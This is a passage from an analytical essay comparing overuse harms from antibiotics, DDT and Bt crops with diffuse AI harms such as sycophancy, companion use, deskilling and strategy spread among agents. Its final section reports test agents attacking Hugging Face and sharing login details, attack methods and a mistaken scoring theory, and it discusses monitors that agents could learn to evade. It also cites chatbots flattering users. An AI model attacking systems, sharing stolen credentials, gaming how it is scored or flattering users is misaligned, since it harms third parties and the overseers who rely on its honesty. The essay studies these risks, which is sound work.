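Other cases show mixed results. Pennings examined quinolone use and resistance in European countries between 2011 and 2021. Resistance in *E. coli* fell in 15 countries that reduced prescriptions and rose in the three that increased them. The only exception was Sweden, where resistance rose somewhat despite lower use. Yet when one Swedish county cut its use of trimethoprim, another antibiotic, by around 85 per cent for two years, resistance barely changed. *Drug resistance reversal* is openly a collection of success stories, and researchers may never have published some of the failures. It does show that reversal is possible, but a government that lets resistance spread in the hope of reversing it later is taking a considerable gamble, because it may not know whether resistance will decline once use falls, as it did with avoparcin, or persist, as it did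 with sulphonamides.

### The death toll

The most thorough estimate of the harm, from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project's *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024), is that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance and 4.71 million were associated with it. The first figure is the number of people who would have lived if every resistant infection had been a susceptible one. The second is the number who would have lived if they had had no infection, including many whom the right antibiotic might not have saved.

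These figures come from statistical models, and for countries without data the researchers had to infer them from data elsewhere. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study of 10,000 hospital patients in 19 Asian countries, which attributed a far greater share of deaths from severe infections to resistance than population models had. The true total could well be higher.

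The trend also depends heavily on age. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by over 80 per cent among people aged 70 and older. Naghavi and colleagues take the fall among children as evidence of how much preventing infections matters. They forecast 1.91 million deaths attributable to resistance in 2050. The University of Oxford (2024), a partner in the project, puts the total from now until 2050 at more than 39 million if policy does not change.

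PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a release on WHO's latest surveillance report, states that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in over 40 per cent of the combinations of bacteria and drugs that WHO tracked, typically by 5 to 15 per cent a year. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* adds that 48 per cent of countries did not report in 2023, and that about half of those that did lacked the systems to produce reliable data. Doctors in poor countries may also send samples for testing mainly after treatment has failed, which would make resistance look more common than it is.

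Europe has better data, and they are discouraging. European governments had aimed to cut infections with resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, by 5 per cent. Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026) reports that these infections instead rose by an estimated 72 per cent between 2019 and 2025. Qazinform's *Patients still at risk as antibiotic resistance plans fall short* reports that resistant bloodstream infections in England reached 21,129 in 2025, although the health service was using fewer antibiotics. These figures suggest that modest restraint in antibiotic use is too weak to reverse the trend when resistant bacteria are already common and spread from patient to patient. They don't show that restraint is useless, since resistance might have risen faster without it.

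### Access, Watch and Reserve

Since 2017 WHO has sorted antibiotics into three groups to help governments and hospitals with stewardship, which means managing a technology so that its benefits last and its harms stay small. Access drugs are first or second choices that treat common infections well and carry a relatively low risk of resistance. Watch drugs may also be a first choice, but only for a limited number of conditions, because bacteria are more likely to become resistant to them. Reserve drugs are meant as a last resort for patients with life-threatening infections that resist other treatment. Some AI developers have likewise begun to offer tiered access to their models.

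The groups account for which antibiotics doctors prescribe, which a simple target to use fewer antibiotics does not. A doctor who switches from a Watch drug to an Access drug writes the same number of prescriptions but puts less pressure on the drugs that are harder to replace. WHO also specifies that all three groups should be in sufficient supply worldwide. This matters because in many places people die for lack of an ordinary antibiotic.

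A United Nations plan sets a target for 70 per cent of antibiotic use to come from the Access group. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Research Shows Many Countries Overuse Antibiotics That Promote Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025) put the share at 52 per cent of doses. The classification is advisory, so it only works where people follow it. By 2026, 173 countries had drawn up national plans against resistance, more than twice as many as in 2017, but only 22 per cent of countries told WHO that they had funded and fully implemented their plan.

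### Fewer antibiotics, or more of them

*Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer et al., 2026) compared resistance and antibiotic use across 114 countries and estimated that 10 per cent lower use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths attributable to resistance each year. That is about 3 per cent of the GRAM total for 2021 and 0.5 per cent of all deaths from bacterial disease. Comparisons between countries cannot prove that lower use would prevent these deaths, and poor countries supplied little of the consumption data.

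A 10 per cent cut is also well short of what the best imaginable rules could achieve, so the deployment share for antibiotics as a whole is probably more than 0.03. But it may be much lower than the 0.93 for growth promotion in Denmark. Farmers there gave up a use they barely needed, whereas many prescriptions treat seriously ill people, and much of the resistance already in circulation would persist for years whatever doctors did. Joy's example is stronger as a warning about careless use on farms and for minor complaints, where using less would do little harm, than as a description of the whole problem.

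Modelling by Naghavi and colleagues also suggested that better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, which include *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, could prevent 11.1 million deaths from resistance. The first figure includes deaths unrelated to resistance, so the two are not strictly comparable. Even so, many more people stand to benefit from getting an antibiotic when they need one than from a modest cut in everyone's use.

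This helps to explain why hardly anyone has drawn from antibiotics the conclusion that Joy drew about robotics, genetics and nanotechnology. *AMR is BIG. Our response is BIGGER* (2026), a campaign page from GARDP, a non-profit antibiotic developer, credits antibiotics with adding 23 years to average life expectancy over the last century and calls for new ones. GARDP has an obvious interest in saying so, and better sanitation, food and vaccines surely deserve some of the credit, but its reasoning does not depend on the exact number. The main harm of resistance is that a drug stops working, which leaves the patient roughly where every patient was before 1940. If Fleming had not discovered penicillin, nobody would have died of penicillin-resistant pneumonia, but Mrs X would have had no penicillin to treat her.

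## Pesticides: resistance, persistence and limits on use

Insects became resistant to DDT, Joy's other example, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. DDT also built up in the bodies of birds and other animals that nobody had meant to poison. Joy mentioned only the resistance. Both problems grew as people sprayed more. Insects can become resistant to almost any insecticide, but the build-up depended on DDT's chemistry.

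Armies first used DDT during the Second World War, against the insects that spread malaria and typhus. Farmers, foresters and householders began using it in the late 1940s. *DDT Ban Takes Effect*, a 1972 press release from the US Environmental Protection Agency, reports that Americans used about 675,000 tons over three decades, and that use peaked at nearly 80 million pounds in 1959.

### Resistant mosquitoes

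*Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control* reports that more than 50 species of *Anopheles*, the mosquitoes that carry malaria, have shown some resistance to DDT since 1946. Joy attributed this to attempts to eliminate the mosquitoes. Health workers sprayed DDT inside houses across several continents, but farmers were using it on crops at the same time, and many mosquitoes breed in puddles and ditches beside fields.

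Scientists have long disagreed about how much of mosquitoes' resistance to insecticides came from farming. Bird (2017), in *Net Loss?*, describes a 1962 WHO study that attributed most of the resistance in some areas, and all of it in others, to farm insecticides. The malaria specialist Jo Lines heard the same explanation in Sudan almost 20 years later and doubted it. He found that resistance there had appeared where and when health workers sprayed houses, and did not match the pattern of crop spraying. In 1988 he concluded that the effect of farming varied widely depending on where each mosquito species breeds, rests and feeds. Evidence from Ethiopia also counts against blaming farms alone. According to *Multiple Insecticide Resistance*, the country used DDT only for public health, yet its mosquitoes became resistant to several insecticides.

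More recent evidence from West Africa again links resistance to farming. It mostly concerns pyrethroids, the insecticides used on bed nets. In Burkina Faso, cotton takes up 5 per cent of farmland and receives 90 per cent of the pesticides. Bird reports that a study there in 2002 found resistant mosquitoes concentrated in the cotton belt, and more of them in the rainy season, when farmers spray. *Cotton pest management practices and the selection of pyrethroid resistance* describes a similar link in Benin, where residues collect in mosquito breeding sites near the cotton. Neither pattern proves that farming caused the resistance, because people in the same districts also sleep under treated nets.

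Low doses of insecticide from farms may help mosquito populations evolve resistance to high ones. A mutation that gives slight protection can save a larva in a puddle with a trace of insecticide, but not a mosquito that lands on a freshly treated net. Years of farm spraying can make such mutations common, and a mosquito that has one may need only one more to survive the net. Several entomologists whom Bird interviewed think this is happening, though they find it hard to demonstrate in the field. WHO holds that nets and house spraying exert most of the selection pressure for resistance.

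Joy's account was therefore incomplete. Malaria campaigns would probably have produced some resistance on their own, but farmers in many places seem to have added to it, and by spraying DDT on cotton they used up part of its value against malaria.

### Build-up in food chains

DDT breaks down slowly and dissolves in fat, so an animal that eats a little every day keeps much of it. A small fish may store the DDT from thousands of water insects, and an osprey that lives on such fish takes in the DDT stored in all of them. *Investigation of DDT resistance mechanisms in Anopheles funestus populations* gives this persistence and build-up as the main reasons for concern about DDT.

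DDT did its most visible harm to birds of prey, which laid eggs with thin shells that broke during incubation. The Environmental Defense Fund's *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar* recounts how the group's founders went to court in New York with evidence that local ospreys were breeding poorly and that their unhatched eggs contained high concentrations of DDT. The group was a party to the dispute, but EBSCO's encyclopedia article *U.S. Government Bans DDT* also attributes the decline in birds to thin eggshells.

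The marine biologist Rachel Carson brought the dangers of pesticides to public attention in 1962 with *Silent Spring*. She argued that people were spreading poisons over whole landscapes with little idea of what they would do to soil, water, wildlife and human health. She objected to the indiscriminate use of insecticides but did not want to abolish them. She also warned that insects were becoming resistant, which was a reason to spray less even for readers unconcerned about wildlife.

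Careful use could not make DDT break down faster, but people could choose how much to use. Between 2000 and 2005, Ethiopia sprayed about 274,000 kilograms of DDT powder a year inside houses, in a programme that protected about five million people. The United States used roughly 130 times that weight in 1959. Spraying indoor walls also puts less DDT into rivers than spraying fields. Governments could therefore stop most of the pollution while keeping the use that saved the most lives, so a high share of the damage to wildlife probably came from how DDT was deployed, unlike with leaded petrol.

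### The American decision of 1972

After three years of government inquiries, EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, cancelled nearly all remaining registrations of DDT products on 14 June 1972. He concluded that continued massive use posed unacceptable risks to the environment and potential harm to human health. His order exempted uses for public health, quarantine and a few minor crops, and manufacturers could still export DDT. The order took effect at the end of the year, to give farmers time to switch to other pesticides and learn to use them safely.

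American use of DDT had already fallen before the ban, to about 13 million pounds in 1971, most of it on cotton. EPA named insect resistance among the reasons, along with better alternatives, public concern and restrictions since 1969. The ban took away a product that was already failing against some pests, so farmers lost less than they would have in 1950.

EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975) shows how DDT's persistence slowed the recovery. The amount of DDT in the average American's diet fell by 86 per cent between 1970 and 1973. The concentration of DDT in people's fat fell by only about a quarter between 1971 and 1973, because their bodies still held DDT from earlier meals. Some of the fall in the diet came before the ban, so the ban did not cause all of it.

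### The exemption for disease control

Other countries also treated farm and public health uses of DDT differently. Zimbabwe banned DDT on farms in 1972 and eventually restricted it to controlling disease-carrying insects, according to *Insecticide resistance in malaria-transmitting mosquitoes in Zimbabwe*. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on chemicals that persist in the environment, applies much the same rule internationally. Countries may still produce or use DDT for public health, mainly against malaria, when they have no safer, effective and affordable alternative, according to *Collective Action against DDT* by the BRS Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

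Countries that use the exemption have to report how much DDT they use, under what conditions, and how it fits into their disease control plans. The treaty's members adopted an updated form for these reports in 2025, according to the Stockholm Convention's *DDT Questionnaires*. The members aim to stop using DDT in the long term. In June 2024, an expert group met in Geneva with delegates from ten countries to discuss how to do this. The group called for cheaper alternatives that have proved effective, and also discussed old stockpiles, which governments still have to store and destroy.

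Some governments have wanted to move faster. According to Africa Fighting Malaria, a group that campaigns for DDT, the European Union proposed a timetable for ending DDT use at an earlier conference, and African countries and India rejected it. The group was plainly hostile to the EU, but its account suggests that countries with malaria had enough influence to protect the exemption.

### The claim that restrictions caused mass malaria deaths

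Some writers blame Carson and the EPA for a return of malaria that killed millions. One example, the libertarian Cato Institute's *Bring Back DDT*, reports that spraying in India cut malaria cases from 100 million a year in 1953 to 150,000 by 1966, and deaths from nearly a million a year in the 1940s to about 1,500. It then turns to an "environmental scare" in the 1970s.

Even if the Indian figures are only roughly right, DDT saved an enormous number of lives. The dates do not fit well with the claim that restrictions then caused millions of deaths. WHO's eradication campaign ran from 1955 to 1969, ending three years before the American order, which allowed exports and did not apply abroad. *The ban of DDT did not cause millions to die from malaria* (Palmer, 2016) adds that countries never stopped producing DDT or using it against malaria. Ethiopia relied on it until 2009.

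Resistance is also too simple an explanation for the campaign's failure, though critics of the claim often offer it. *Monitoring the operational impact of insecticide usage for malaria control* finds little evidence for it in Africa, where malaria kills the most people. Bird cites a review of 75 resurgences of malaria since 1930, of which insecticide resistance may explain 14. She also names politics and drug-resistant parasites among the causes of the campaign's failure.

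South Africa provides the best evidence that giving up DDT can be dangerous. Malaria cases there quadrupled between 1996 and 2000, when its malaria programme switched from DDT to pyrethroids, which local mosquitoes could survive. Bird calls this the only convincing link between insecticide resistance and a rise in illness. A health ministry that drops DDT before testing the substitute on local mosquitoes may therefore cause deaths, even if the law never required it to stop using DDT.

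Pressure from abroad could have had a similar effect, because permission to use DDT is of little help to a poor country if donors will not pay for it. In 2006 WHO publicly endorsed spraying DDT indoors, which suggests that some people had been discouraged from using it. Restrictions and disapproval may well have led to some deaths, but the record does not support the claim that a ban on DDT killed millions.

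### Refuges for susceptible insects

DDT's users reacted to resistance after it appeared, but regulators in several countries planned for it in advance when seed companies introduced Bt crops in 1996. Bt is short for *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium whose proteins kill some insects by attacking the gut. Growers had sprayed these proteins for decades before genetic engineers transferred the genes for them into cotton and maize, so that the plants made the proteins themselves.

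Bt crops produce an insecticide all season, so they select for resistant insects all season. In 1997 experts predicted that pests could overcome these crops in as little as three years. To slow resistance, regulators in several countries required farmers to plant a refuge, an area of ordinary plants where susceptible insects could feed and breed.

A refuge works best when resistance is recessive, meaning that an insect survives the Bt crop only if it inherits the resistance gene from both parents. Such insects are extremely rare at first. One that survives on the crop will most likely mate with one of the many susceptible insects from the refuge. Their offspring have only one copy of the gene, so the crop kills them.

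The effect is easy to calculate. Let q be the frequency of the resistance gene, which is its share of all copies of that gene in the insect population, and let it start at 0.001. With random mating, q² of the insects, or one in a million, have two resistant copies, and about one in 500 has a single copy. Suppose that the refuge covers 20 per cent of the land, that insects are evenly spread, and that all those in the refuge survive. If only insects with two copies survive on the crop, the frequency in the next generation is

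q' = (0.2q + 0.8q²) / (0.2 + 0.8q²) ≈ 0.001004

The top line counts resistant copies among the survivors, and the bottom line counts all copies. The gene becomes only 0.4 per cent more common. If a single copy is enough to survive, the crop spares many more resistant insects and the frequency becomes

q' = q / (0.2 + 0.8(2q − q²)) ≈ 0.005

which is a fivefold rise in one generation. Repeating the calculation shows how quickly the two cases diverge.

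| Copies needed to survive | Refuge | Gene frequency after one generation | Generations until it passes one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 20% | 0.001004 | about 260 |
| One | 20% | 0.005 | 6 |
| Two | None | 1 | 1 |
| One | None | 0.5 | 1 |

For a pest with five generations a year, 260 generations take about half a century, and six take little more than a year. Without a refuge, if an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene to survive, the crop kills all but one insect in a million. The field looks almost free of pests, but every survivor is resistant, and if the survivors mate with each other, all their offspring will be resistant too.

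Seed companies can partly control whether resistance is recessive. If a plant makes enough toxin to kill insects with only one copy of the resistance gene, resistance is recessive in practice, so regulators usually pair refuges with a high dose. The model assumes that insects move freely between the refuge and the crop and that none arrive from other districts. Farmers can spoil a refuge by spraying it, which kills the susceptible insects it is supposed to supply.

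### Results in the field

The entomologist Bruce Tabashnik and his colleagues have tracked insect resistance to Bt crops for years. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) covers 73 cases from the first 25 years of these crops, where a case is one pest species in one country exposed to one Bt toxin. In 30 cases, the pest had not become less susceptible. In 26, there was practical resistance, meaning the crop worked less well in the field. The other 17 were early warnings, in which some insects had inherited lower susceptibility but the crop still seemed to work.

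Cases of practical resistance rose from 3 in 2005 to 16 in 2016, according to *Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops and prospects for sustainability*. The count reached 26 in 2020. Tabashnik (2025), in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*, found practical resistance in 30 of 80 cases, and *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* gives at least 31. These totals alone cannot show whether refuges work, because they partly reflect how many toxins farmers have planted and for how long, and a pest that is still susceptible may have had little exposure.

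The pink bollworm, a caterpillar that feeds mainly on cotton, provides a better test. Farmers in Arizona planted refuges for the first ten years of Bt cotton, and the bollworm remained susceptible. From 2006 a control programme released 11.4 billion sterile moths, so that any resistant survivor would probably mate without producing young. The US government declared the pest eradicated in 2018. In India, where refuges were scarce, the same species became resistant to cotton with two toxins in under ten years.

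Farmers in China created refuges by accident. The government did not require refuges, and resistance began to rise. *Governing evolution* (Carrière, Brown and colleagues, 2019) describes how growers then switched to second-generation seed from Bt hybrids, which was cheaper. A quarter of the plants grown from this seed lacked the toxin, so susceptible insects could survive throughout the fields, and resistance declined. The farmers chose the seed to save money, so unusual concern about resistance can't explain the decline.

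Australia and the United States both grew cotton with a single Bt toxin that did not reach a high dose against their bollworms. Australia kept 70 per cent of its cotton as refuge, and its bollworms were still susceptible in 2004. The United States required at least 4 per cent, and resistance appeared by 2002. Australian growers switched to two-toxin cotton within a year, but American growers planted both kinds side by side for eight years, which let insects adapt to one toxin at a time. The pests were different species, so the size of the refuge may not explain the whole difference.

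### Whether farmers plant the refuges

Farmers who plant a refuge let insects eat part of their crop. Each farmer bears the cost this year, while the whole district benefits later, so the incentive to cheat resembles the incentive to take an unnecessary antibiotic. Yet some growers plant more Bt maize than is in their own interest. Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers' profits* (2025) reports that many farmers in the American Corn Belt pay for rootworm protection they do not need. Beckwith, in *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt*, gives the study's estimate of farmers' total loss as $1.6 billion. Showing these farmers how much they lose might reduce the overuse.

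The EPA polices American farmers through the seed companies, which must write refuges into their contracts with growers, check compliance and report each year. No-Till Farmer's *Concerns About Refuge Acres* reports that in 2008, among growers of maize protected against both corn borers and rootworms, 72 per cent planted a large enough refuge and 66 per cent planted it close enough to the crop, so at most 66 per cent did both. Compliance had often been above 90 per cent between 2003 and 2005. The penalty was also weak. A company had to refuse seed to a grower who broke the rules twice in five years, but the grower could buy from a competitor.

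Elsewhere the results ranged from very good to very poor. In Australia, where growers sign contracts and the seed company audits them, Carrière and colleagues judge the system very successful. Brazil left refuges voluntary, and as few as 20 per cent of growers may have followed the recommendations. India required refuges but did not require anyone to check whether its more than seven million cotton growers planted them, and most did not. Some had bought unapproved seed that came without refuge seed.

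Spain has done much better, at least by farmers' own account. *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Devos and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 196 of the 204 farmers required to plant a refuge said they had done so. Farms with less than five hectares of Bt maize are exempt, so a cluster of small farms can cover a large area with no refuge. Messéan and colleagues also could not rule out that one pest, the Mediterranean corn borer, was becoming less susceptible in north-eastern Spain.

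Seed companies avoid relying on each farmer's cooperation by mixing ordinary seed into bags of Bt seed, so that anyone who plants the crop also plants a refuge. According to Seed World, the share of surveyed American growers who planted only such mixtures rose from 18 per cent in 2013 to 47 per cent in 2014. But some caterpillars crawl from plant to plant, and one that takes only a few bites of a Bt plant may get too small a dose to kill it.

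### What made control feasible

Control worked best when someone knew who the users were. Australia's seed company could name every customer and stop supplying those who broke the rules, whereas Indian officials would have had to visit millions of small farms. But even a well-organised group needs a reason to act. Burkina Faso's cotton union strongly influences which pesticides some 350,000 farm owners use, but when Bird visited, its officials had never heard that spraying cotton might affect malaria.

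DDT and Bt seed are also physical products. A government can restrict factories, track tonnage and inspect warehouses, and a farmer who uses up a sack of DDT has to buy another. Seed is harder to control because a crop produces more of it, as the unapproved cotton in India and the second-generation seed in China show. But an inspector can still test a plant for the Bt toxin and measure the refuge beside it.

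Regulators learned from monitoring when their rules were failing, though sometimes late. Analysts could measure DDT in eggs and human fat, and entomologists can expose insects to a known dose and count the survivors. In Canada, required tests found no resistance in the European corn borer for over two decades. Resistance to one Bt toxin then turned up in Nova Scotia in 2018, and *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer* reports that small plots planted as an early warning revealed resistance to two more between 2019 and 2023. Such plots may be especially useful where farmers grow little Bt maize and few people expect a problem.

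Limits on pesticide use were easier to accept where growers had substitutes. American cotton growers had other insecticides by 1972, and Australian growers had a two-toxin variety ready before the one-toxin variety failed. Malaria programmes had fewer choices. In 2017 every insecticide approved for bed nets was a pyrethroid, so a country whose mosquitoes had become resistant could not switch its nets to another class of insecticide.

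## AI harms that build up through widespread use

Antibiotics and DDT did much of their damage through many separate uses that each seemed reasonable, and everyday use of chatbots might do the same. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that laws which sort AI systems into risk categories miss harms that arise when models, companies and users interact, even if none of them is a problem on its own. The Swann Committee's categories had a similar gap, which allowed the use of avoparcin. Paz's paper contains no measurements, but other researchers have begun to measure the effects of flattering advice, artificial companions and reliance on AI at work.

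### Flattering advice

Chatbots tend to agree with people who ask them for advice, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault in all 2,000 cases, but on average the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51 per cent of them.

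The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to a less agreeable one, and they were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also thought its answers were better and were keener to use it again. The researchers measured people's intentions straight after one conversation, so they can't tell how many apologies the flattery prevented.

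Some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never used the chatbot, just as Fleming's Mrs X never misused penicillin. Users may also affect one another through training. Developers adjust models to suit users' preferences, so each person who approves of a flattering answer may make the next model slightly more flattering for everyone. Cheng and colleagues warn of this effect but did not measure it. It would work much like selection for resistance, since traits that users approve of would become more common in later models.

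In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group had none. At the end, people who had used the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who had used the neutral chatbot, although they spent just as much time with others.

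The 0.19-point difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect of ordinary use may be smaller. They argue that even small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users. Overuse does damage in this way, through small effects that add up, but three weeks is too short to tell whether this effect would grow, level off or fade.

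Asking people to choose better chatbots would probably not help much. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent preferred the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. Changing the chatbot was easier, since the researchers could make the neutral version by giving the same underlying model different instructions and adding a second step to remove approving language. In a separate experiment, people rated the neutral and flattering versions about equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

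Most of this harm therefore seems to come from training and design, and developers could reduce it without anyone using chatbots less. That would be more like taking lead out of petrol than prescribing fewer antibiotics. Commercial incentives are an obstacle in both cases. General Motors could not patent ethanol, an alternative to lead, and a developer that removes flattery may lose users to one that keeps it.

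### Artificial companions

Some people use chatbots mainly for company. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personalities. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. Those who were using chatbots more intensively by then spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

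The link between chatbot use and lower well-being through less time with others is weak. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of that time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations of well-being. Together, these figures imply a difference in well-being of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, too small to notice in a single user. The second survey also measured chatbot use and time with others simultaneously, so some people may have turned to a chatbot because they already had little company. Of the original users, 63 per cent did not take part in that survey.

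Experiments are more reassuring. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes another study, without a control group, in which people who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier and more dependent on it. Still, three weeks of assigned chatting may be a poor guide to the effects on someone who has sought out a companion every night for a year.

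If AI companions do harm, most of it probably falls on the user, so this case is closer to Joy's grandmother's rule, which concerned her patients' own health, than to antibiotic resistance. Limiting hours of use might help people who would otherwise see friends, but it could leave others with nobody to talk to. Researchers do not yet know how much harm there is, so they cannot estimate what share of it a different pattern of use would prevent.

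### Loss of skill

The clearest parallel with antibiotics may be in hospitals. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. He also reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rate without the software fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after they began using it routinely. The software helps the patient being examined, but any loss of skill harms later patients whose doctors have to work without it.

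The Polish study compared results before and after the software arrived, so something else may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled over the same period, from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI software. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

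| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the software. The study was small, though, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Polyp counts are also a less established measure than adenoma detection.

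The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, it would be more like resistance to avoparcin, which fell quickly after Denmark banned the drug, than resistance to sulphonamides, which persisted. Even a temporary loss matters if the software fails in a hospital that uses it every day.

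Relying on AI may do more harm to people who have not yet acquired a skill than to those who have. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. When help cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Because participants chose whether to ask, the two groups may have differed in other ways, although the researchers statistically adjusted for initial ability. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached elite programming contests.

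None of this proves that AI is eroding skills across society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it is hard to establish whether this is happening. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but they involve few people. Companies' usage records cover millions of people but do not show what those people can do without AI. Antibiotic resistance is easier to detect because doctors can send a sample to a laboratory.

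Hospitals could probably prevent most of the loss by having doctors do some examinations without AI, much as farmers plant refuges of ordinary cotton. Like refuges, this would give up some of the technology's benefit. If the software raises detection by 14.4 percentage points, as in the trial of 685 patients, doctors who did one examination in ten without it would miss adenomas in about 1.4 more of every 100 patients. Experienced doctors like the Norwegians, who gained nothing from the software, would miss almost no additional adenomas.

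The choice is harder for trainees. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving them priority because the software helps them most, but the puzzle experiment suggests that learners also most need to practise without it. Schools and hospitals already supervise trainees and can manage this with rules on when to use AI, so the lessons of antibiotic stewardship apply here almost unchanged.

### Strategies that spread between AI agents

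In *Interactive Alignment*, the Princeton University economist Chassang (2026) asks whether a population of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would keep serving people while trading and competing with one another. The paper suggests that useful strategies could spread between agents through the text, code and files they share, as resistance genes spread between bacteria.

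He used a game in which 100 AI-run farms grow barley or hops and trade to make beer. Each farm chooses how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. It has a short list of written principles, which a language model applies and revises every round. Forty farms then close, and new ones replace them. The more a farm invested, the more likely it is to win new farms, which inherit its principles.

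Generosity is a handicap under these rules. If a farm invests i and the average is m, the expected number of farms with its principles in the next round is

0.6 + 0.4 × i/m

Suppose harvests are equal, every trade goes ahead and nobody rewrites any principles. If one farm in 100 keeps all its beer while the others give away half, it invests almost twice the average, so selfish farms become about 39 per cent more common in the first round. They outnumber the rest after 15 rounds.

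Chassang tried to prevent this by having farms refuse to trade with selfish ones. He ran each set of starting principles ten times, for 100 rounds.

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans |
|---|---|
| Give away at least half | 13.9% |
| Also refuse partners who do not commit to giving 40% | 21.6% |
| Also refuse partners who are not selective themselves | 26.7% |
| Give less to selfish partners, and relax the trading rules when others give little | 33.0% |

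The most flexible principles worked best, but giving declined in every version. Under the first three sets, it had fallen to about 6 per cent in the last 20 rounds. Chassang made farms close and principles change unusually fast to reduce computation, so the game cannot be used to predict how quickly real agents would change. Every farm could also read its partner's principles, which may be impossible with real agents.

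There is some evidence that agents also pass on strategies outside the game. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators' reports, which Chassang quotes, describe a message board where the agents exchanged discoveries, login details and methods of attack. One agent passed on its findings together with a mistaken theory of how the test was scored, and later agents adopted the theory. The reports do not suggest that agents made full copies of themselves, as the farms in effect do. There is therefore good evidence that text can carry a strategy from one agent to another, but long-term selection among agents remains a conjecture.

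Chassang draws three lessons from antibiotic resistance. The first resembles Fleming's warning about weak doses. He argues that laboratories should not expose agents to weak safeguards without containing them, because the agents may learn ways around the safeguards and pass them on. He also wants oversight of experiments that deliberately train agents to get past safeguards, in proportion to the abilities they could produce. Finally, he proposes keeping some advanced models out of general use, like WHO's Reserve antibiotics, so that other agents cannot adapt to the models that monitor them. He offers no measurements showing that an unfamiliar monitor would catch more, and holding back advanced models would deprive the public of their benefits.

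Much as hospitals isolate infected patients, a company's engineers can keep agents apart, limit the files they share and delete whatever a misbehaving agent leaves behind. These measures could prevent much of the spread of misbehavior within the company, but they would be much harder to apply once agents with thousands of different owners did business with one another. Isolation also doesn't fix whatever in an agent's training led it to break the rules.

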